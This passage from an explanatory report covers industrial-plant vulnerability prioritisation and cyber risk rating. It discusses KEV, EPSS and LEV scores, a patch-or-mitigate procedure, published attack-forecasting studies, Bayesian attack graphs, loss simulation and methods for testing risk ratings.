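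The bigger problem is how to interpret the 1.32%. It is a minimum, because CISA may not have listed every exploited flaw and attackers had had only a few months to use the newest ones. It also isn't unusually low. The catalog held about 0.5% of all published flaws in December 2022, and it included 2.2% of Koscinski and colleagues' Microsoft flaws. The comparison is loose because these groups differ in age and severity, but it gives no sign that serious industrial flaws are especially unlikely to be exploited.

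The denominator of the 1.32% is also uncertain. EmberOT's count of 508 CISA industrial advisories in 2025 agrees with Dutta's in *Analyzing the Latest ICS-CERT Advisories and Their Impact on Your Security Program*. But EmberOT says these advisories covered 28.3% of industrial flaws in 2024 and 17.5% in 2025, while the security company Forescout puts the shares at 58% and 22%. The two must be counting different sets of flaws, and using a different set would change the 1.32%.

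### What a plant can use instead

The KEV catalog is useful to plants despite its small size. Only US federal civilian agencies are required to follow it, but operators of critical infrastructure have widely adopted it, according to runZero's *KEVology*. A listing is evidence that attackers have used or tried to use the flaw, and because CISA requires a remedy before listing, the plant can usually act on it. The remedy may not be a patch. In EmberOT's data, 45% of advisories recommended new hardware, and 7.5% concerned products that will never get a fix. For these, a listing is a reason to isolate the equipment or replace it sooner.

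The catalog is incomplete, and in May 2025 researchers at NIST and CISA proposed a metric that could help to find what it lacks. (A news report on it appears among the references of Kris Yotam's wiki's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*.) Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw. It does this by combining the flaw's EPSS scores from successive 30-day periods in the past:

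LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This resembles the yearly conversion, but uses the recorded scores instead of assuming a constant one. For a flaw that scored 0.5% in ten periods and 20% in two, LEV is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ × 0.8² ≈ 39%. A current score of 0.5% would not reflect the two higher scores.

LEV still treats the periods as independent, so small scores add up with age. A flaw whose score stayed at 0.3% for five years would reach a LEV probability of about 17% without any evidence of an attack. For industrial equipment, LEV also reflects any gaps in the sensor data. It may help staff decide which old flaws to investigate, but it cannot establish that attackers have used one.

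### Deciding whether to patch or mitigate

Anthropic advises organisations to patch everything in the KEV catalog first and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, CSO reports. That is reasonable for an office network, but a plant has to consider reachability and physical consequences before the EPSS score, partly because the scores are less reliable for its equipment and partly because patching may require a shutdown. The procedure below draws on an untested combination of EmberOT's five factors (exploitability, network reachability, importance of the equipment, operational impact and feasibility of patching) and a decision tree that CISA developed for government and critical infrastructure.

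1. **Match flaws to equipment.** Use the vendors' own advisories as well as CISA's, since many industrial flaws never get a CISA advisory. Include products whose flaws have no CVE record.
2. **Look for known exploitation.** Check the KEV catalog, vendor notices and government alerts. If attackers are using the flaw, ignore its EPSS score and go to step 5 at once.
3. **Find out who can reach it.** If the equipment is open to the internet, close that route immediately, whatever the score. Then check paths from the office network, remote-access services and contractors' laptops.
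4. **Judge the physical consequence.** CISA's tree gives its highest impact rating to any flaw that could cause irreversible harm to people, even on equipment that matters little to the organisation's mission. Treat such flaws as urgent if an attacker could plausibly reach them.
5. **Choose the remedy.** Patch if the vendor has approved the update, staff have tested it on spare equipment, and the plant can schedule the outage safely. Otherwise, restrict which machines can connect, disable the vulnerable function, or block the relevant commands. Confirm that the restriction works and doesn't interfere with control or emergency access.
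6. **Use EPSS to order the rest.** A high score should move a flaw up the list, but a low one should not cancel a concern from steps 2 to 4. Set the threshold by how many flaws staff can handle, and check it after every new version. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same threshold meant a different amount of work in version 4 than in version 3.
7. **Set a date and triggers for review.** A flaw that waits for the next outage needs a temporary safeguard in the meantime. Look again if CISA lists it, if someone publishes exploit code, or if a network change makes the equipment easier to reach.

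Suppose the flaws in the ABB controllers are not in the KEV catalog, only one engineering workstation can reach the controllers, and the next outage is five months away. At a constant 0.501% a month, the chance that the sensors record an attempt anywhere before the outage is about 2.5%. Staff could reasonably restrict and monitor the workstation now and install ABB's update during the outage. If the controllers were reachable from the internet, the chance would still be 2.5%, but staff should disconnect them that day.

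## Forecasting incidents and computing a risk rating

EPSS estimates whether anyone in the world will try to exploit a flaw. A plant's owner also needs to know how likely an attack on that site is and how much it would cost. Researchers have tried to forecast what an intruder will do next, how many attacks will occur in the coming days, and which organisations will suffer a breach. No one seems to have published a test of such forecasts on industrial sites.

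### The intruder's next step

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the research organisation MITRE, gives forecasters a common vocabulary. Given the ATT&CK techniques that analysts have already seen in an attack, the model in *Technique Inference Engine* (2025) suggests others that the same attacker is likely to use, much as a shopping site recommends products. It learns from published reports of past attacks. A technique missing from a report may have gone unnoticed, so the model has no confirmed examples of techniques that attackers did not use. Its ranked suggestions help analysts decide where to look, but they don't predict when the attacker will take the next step.

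Other systems with similar aims identify current or past attack activity instead of forecasting it. Wang and Stadler (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors*, estimate which stage an intrusion has reached, and call this prediction because the output is a probability. On recordings from an office-type network, with nine stages to distinguish, their best model was right 87% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.53, probably because a few common stages dominate the accuracy. All eight recordings contain the same attack with its stages in the same order, so the test does not show how well the model would work on a different attack. For industrial systems, *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) links process observations to attack techniques that have already been used, such as changing a control parameter, and keeps the supporting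 evidence with each match.

### Daily attack counts at two companies

The largest public effort to forecast attacks was CAUSE, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It aimed to forecast and detect attacks hours to weeks earlier than existing methods, according to IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Program Overview*. IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)* lists four main contractors.

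The participating companies supplied records of malicious emails, visits to malicious web addresses, and malware on users' computers. Companies see such events all the time, which makes them easier to study than breaches. But few of these events become breaches, so they are less relevant to a plant.

Goyal, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks*, forecast the number of events per day. One of their models was a standard time-series model, which after any differencing has the form

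y_t = c + Σ α_i y_(t−i) + Σ β_j e_(t−j) + Σ γ_k x_(k,t) + e_t

Here y_t is the count on day t, e_t is that day's forecast error, and each x_k is an outside signal, such as how often hackers' forums mention a certain word. The other model was a neural network. The team tried 285 outside signals and reported the best ones. With its best signal, the neural network had an F1 between 0.43 and 0.65, depending on the company and the kind of event. In two of the six cases, the time-series model did best with no outside signal. For malware at one company, this version scored 0.622, slightly more than the neural network with its best signal (0.619).

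Some of the apparent gains were probably luck, because the researchers seem to have picked the best signals using the same months they reported results for. With 285 candidate signals, some will match seven months of data by chance. For one of the two companies, a useful signal was the number of flaws in Red Hat's Linux products. This surprised the researchers because both companies used Microsoft products.

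*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) learns rules for predicting attacks from hackers' forums and markets. For example, a rule might give a company a 40% to 50% chance of receiving a malicious email exactly three days after a forum mentions a certain product. The system's F1 score ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 over 17 tests. In three of them, it scored lower than a baseline that issued random warnings at the historical rate.

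The gain over the baseline came mostly from issuing more warnings. Adding up the results for one of the companies, a defence contractor, gives 174 warnings from the system in three months, 41 of which matched one of the 113 events. The random baseline issued about 73 warnings, of which about 21 matched. The system therefore predicted 36% of events against the baseline's 19%, but a slightly smaller share of its warnings were correct (24% against 29%).

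Forecasting counts is still hard. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried a seasonal version of the same time-series model on reported sightings of individual software flaws. It proved unreliable because the data were sparse and came in bursts. For short forecasts, they suggest a simple curve that decays after each burst. Attacks on a single plant would be far sparser than these sightings.

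### Which organisation will be breached

In 2015, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast breaches using only what outsiders can observe (*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*). They took victims from more than 1,000 public incident reports and calculated 258 features for each network. One feature measured the network's size, and five measured poor maintenance, such as the share of websites with security certificates that browsers do not trust. Most of the others tracked how many of the network's addresses were on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how long the owners took to clean them up.

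A random forest trained on earlier incidents and tested on later ones flagged 90% of the victims and 10% of the other networks. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 88% and 4%. On the largest set of incidents, accuracy held up when the forecast period increased from one month to a year.

These results look less impressive given that fewer than 1,000 of the 2.9 million networks were known victims. If there were 1,000 and the model flagged 88% of them along with 4% of the other networks, it would flag about 117,000 networks, and only one in 133 would be a known victim. The true share of victims would be higher, because many breaches go unreported. A flagged network would still be 22 times as likely as the average network to be a known victim. That could help an insurer compare applicants, but it would be a poor basis for an emergency response.

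Some of the model's accuracy may come from telling large networks from small ones. When a victim's website was on a hosting company's network, the researchers labelled the whole hosting network as the victim, but they drew the comparison networks at random from all 2.9 million. They did not report a comparison limited to networks of similar size. Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, and the model used no information about the organisation's industry, so the study is weak evidence about intrusions into control equipment.

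Newer work tries to add information about the organisation itself. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) looks for data beyond internet scans that can be matched to an organisation's web domain. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) estimates which types of incident an organisation will have and how many per year. It found that adding details about each organisation to conventional risk factors made the estimates more robust, but that the lack of good public incident data limits such models.

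An owner also cannot use a forecast of this kind to work out what to change. *STRisk* (2024) describes a study by Sen and Borle in which organisations that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of breaches. Security spending probably doesn't cause breaches. Organisations with more to steal may spend more on security, or organisations that spend more may notice more of their breaches.

Training a similar model for industrial sites would be difficult, since Ginter and colleagues found only 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, and many of those reached only office computers.

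### Building a rating from steps and consequences

An analyst who has too few past incidents to learn from can build a risk rating from its parts, usually starting with an attack graph. This is a map in which each node is a position an intruder could hold and each arrow is a step from one position to another. Attack graphs suit industrial networks because, as Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, the damage often depends more on how an intruder moves between machines than on the severity of any one flaw.

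A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the graph. Each node gets a probability that depends only on the nodes leading into it, its parents, so the probability of any complete scenario is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose an intruder can reach a plant's control network in two ways. In any week there is a 1% chance that someone breaks into the office network and, if that happens, an 8% chance that they cross into the control network. There is also a 0.02% chance that someone gets in directly through the maintenance firm's remote access. If the two routes are independent, the weekly probability of an intrusion is

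1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.08)(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.1%

These numbers are invented, and in practice most of them would come from expert judgement. The independence assumption is wrong if one stolen password opens both routes. The network then needs a node for the password, or it will underestimate the chance that both routes fail together.

The analyst then needs a consequence model, which gives the possible results of an intrusion and their costs:

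| Result of the intrusion | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and clean-up only | 60% | $0.5 million |
| Production stops for several days | 30% | $4 million |
| Damaged equipment | 10% | $35 million |

The average loss is $5 million, so the expected loss is 0.1% × $5 million = $5,000 a week.

### Updating the rating after an alarm

Suppose the plant has a detector that raises an alarm in 80% of weeks with an intrusion and in 5% of weeks without one. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

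P(intrusion | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%

The expected loss for that week rises from $5,000 to about $79,000. After a week without an alarm, it falls to about $1,050. Averaged over all weeks, the expected loss is still $5,000, because the detector reduces risk only if staff act on its alarms.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability. If the weekly probability of an intrusion were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the probability after an alarm would be about 0.16% and the expected loss about $8,000. An investigation that costs $20,000 and would prevent the whole loss would be worthwhile at 0.1% but not at 0.01%, although the detector and the alarm are the same.

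A second alarm the following week is harder to interpret. If false alarms were independent from week to week, two alarms during the same suspected intrusion would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 20%. But if both alarms came from the same worn sensor, the second would add almost no information.

### Simulating losses over a year

An expected loss does not show the spread of possible losses, so the analyst simulates many years. For each simulated week, the software draws a random number to decide whether an intrusion occurs, and if one does, it draws the loss from the consequence table.

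If the weekly probability of an intrusion is 0.1%, the average loss is $260,000 a year. But in 100,000 simulated years, about 94,900 would have no intrusion, and about 520 would have equipment damage and a loss of at least $35 million. The losses in those 520 years matter more than the average to an owner deciding how much insurance to buy.

Repeating the simulation would typically change the 520 by about 23 in either direction, but lowering the weekly probability to 0.01% would reduce it to about 52. A simulation should therefore also vary its uncertain inputs, drawing a different intrusion probability for each run from a range that fits the evidence.

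For most plants, the incident record is consistent with a wide range of yearly incident probabilities. Suppose an owner has run ten plants for two years without an incident. If each plant has a yearly incident probability of p, the chance of 20 incident-free plant-years is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance stays above 5% as long as p is below 13.9%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on each plant's yearly risk is about 14%.

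The two weekly estimates in the example correspond to about 5% and 0.5% a year. Twenty plant-years without an incident would occur 35% of the time under the higher estimate and 90% under the lower one, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower one, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The owner would need 59 incident-free plant-years to rule out an annual risk of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. Those years would also have to be free of undetected intrusions, which a plant can't be sure of unless it monitors its network.

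### Four scores for one power grid

Analysts often take the probabilities in an attack graph from published vulnerability scores, so the choice of scoring system can change the rating. Hellsten's team compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian grid network that attackers shut down in December 2015. That attack cut power to as many as 225,000 customers for about three hours. The real network's configuration is not public, so the researchers built a simplified version with 12 systems and 27 software products. The simplified version had 592 known flaws, some in several places, giving 659 records.

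Besides CVSS and EPSS, the comparison includes IronMiner, a proprietary Lockheed Martin score that uses threat intelligence, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that outputs one of four recommended actions. Three of the six researchers work for Lockheed Martin.

Hellsten and colleagues report a high degree of disagreement between scoring systems, though it varied by pair. EPSS and IronMiner, which both estimate the likelihood of exploitation, had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two versions of CVSS had higher correlations on their matching parts, at 0.82 for impact and 0.86 for exploitability. EPSS and IronMiner correlated only moderately with CVSS, which measures severity. SSVC correlated weakly with nearly everything, partly because it put 621 of the 659 records in its lowest category, so most records were tied.

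The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Among the 113 flaws with complete CVSS data, the median CVSS score was 7.5 out of 10, while the median EPSS score was 3% over 30 days, or 35% when the researchers extended it to a year. If an attacker had to exploit two such flaws in a row, an analyst who misread CVSS scores as probabilities would put the chance of success at 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%. The yearly EPSS scores would give about 12%, and the 30-day scores 0.09%. With the same $5 million loss, the risk ratings would range from $4,500 to $2.8 million. None of these ratings measures the risk to a particular plant.

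The researchers propose two ways to combine the scores:

risk score = w₁ × CVSS + w₂ × EPSS + w₃ × SSVC

priority score = CVSS × (SSVC / 10) × (1 + EPSS)

Here the weights add up to 1, and SSVC's four actions become the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 10. One flaw might have a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS score of 1% and an SSVC value of 2, and another 6.5, 30% and 8. The second flaw has the higher risk score with equal weights (4.9 against 3.9), but the first does when CVSS has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each (6.3 against 5.6). In the priority score, EPSS can at most double the result, while SSVC can change it fivefold. Hellsten and colleagues describe both formulas as unvalidated heuristics.

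The published results are score distributions and correlations. They include no simulated attacks, so they cannot show which score would have protected the grid best. Fixing software flaws might not have been enough anyway. In the researchers' timeline of the real attack, the attackers sent phishing emails, took over the login system, and then opened the breakers from the operators' own screens. The timeline names no particular software flaw.

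### What the risk classifiers learn from

Some researchers train a classifier to produce the risk assessment directly. Kure, Islam and colleagues, in *Asset Criticality and Risk Prediction for an Effective Cyber Security Risk Management*, propose one for cyber-physical systems, and Yeboah-Ofori, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Threat Predictive Analytics for Improving Cyber Supply Chain Security*, propose one for supply chains. A classifier can only learn to reproduce its labels, so the labels determine what its accuracy means:

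| Output | Source of the labels or scores | Outcome or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Kure: type of incident | Reports of 7,834 past incidents | Outcome, but with no incident-free cases |
| Kure: importance of each asset | Expert ratings and 125 hand-written rules | Judgement |
| Kure: effectiveness of each safeguard | Assessors' scores from 1 to 5 | Judgement |
| Yeboah-Ofori: malware | Data from Windows computers | Outcome, but not specific to supply chains |
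| Yeboah-Ofori: vulnerable points | The researchers' earlier table of threats | Judgement |

Kure and colleagues sort incidents into ten types, such as espionage, denial of service, and lost or stolen equipment. Since every row in their data is an incident, the model cannot estimate how likely an incident is. Its inputs include the affected equipment, the attacker's methods and how the victim discovered the incident, most of which nobody knows beforehand. These inputs can also reveal the type the model is meant to predict, as when a record of a stolen laptop belongs to the "lost and stolen assets" type.

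The reported accuracy is also inconsistent. For inputs describing safeguards, a decision tree's accuracy is listed as 39% in a table and 79% in the text. The neural network was right about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten types, so something probably went wrong in training.

The asset ratings show how a formula can obscure a judgement. The paper's power-grid example rates assets on five criteria, which do not include physical harm. Assessors gave the SCADA system the maximum score for availability and integrity but low scores for two others. The rules rated it "medium critical", below a database of customer and company records.

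Yeboah-Ofori and colleagues trained their models on about 40,000 records from Windows computers. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.67, only modestly better than guessing. The paper's headline accuracy of 85% comes from a separate table of 360 cases, in which the model catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 25%. A classifier with those rates would normally have an AUC of at least 0.82, so the two sets of results are very unlikely to come from the same test.

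Expert judgement can still be useful, and for a rare event it may be all an analyst has. But a model's high accuracy at reproducing experts' ratings doesn't show that those ratings are correct. Checking that requires comparing them with later incidents.

### How to test a rating

A tester needs ratings expressed as probabilities, a fixed definition of an incident, and many plants. Suppose an insurer rates 200 plants at the start of a year:

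| Stated yearly risk | Plants | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 |
| 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 |

If the ratings are well calibrated, about nine plants will have an incident, and the numbers in each row will be close to those expected. In most years, the total would vary between four and 15 by chance alone. If every plant's true risk were double the stated one, the total would exceed 15 about three times in four, so one year of data from 200 plants would probably be enough to detect an error that large. It would often not be enough to detect a smaller error, and a single plant's record would be almost no use for checking the ratings.

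The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate risky plants from safe ones. If incidents in the example occurred at exactly the forecast rates, the insurer's ratings would score 0.042. Giving every plant the average risk of 4.5% would score 0.043, and giving every plant zero risk would score 0.045. Even a perfectly calibrated rating that separates plants with a fivefold difference in risk would therefore score only about 2% better than the average. A vendor's low Brier score means little without the score of a simple alternative for comparison, such as the industry average or a rating based only on size.

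Loss predictions need a separate test. If the model is accurate, about half of the incidents should cost more than its median loss, and about one in ten should cost more than its 90th percentile. With nine incidents a year, the tester could check the median within a few years, but checking the predictions for rare, very expensive incidents would take far longer.

An owner can test some of the inputs. If staged intrusions set off the detector in 20 of 25 attempts, its recall is probably between 61% and 91%, and the expected loss after an alarm in the earlier example would be between $60,000 and $90,000. The false-alarm rate matters more, because three false alarms in 52 quiet weeks could mean a weekly rate from about 1% to 16%, which would put the expected loss anywhere from $25,000 to more than $300,000. Several years of records, or records from several similar plants, would narrow that range.

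The probability of an intrusion is the hardest input to check, because checking it depends on real attacks. Owners could check it faster by also counting the intrusions they stopped in the office network, which are more common than those that reach the controllers. In the example, a 1% weekly chance of an office break-in implies about one every two years at each plant, or about ten a year across 20 plants. If the owners counted 40, the analyst would know within a year that the rating was too low.
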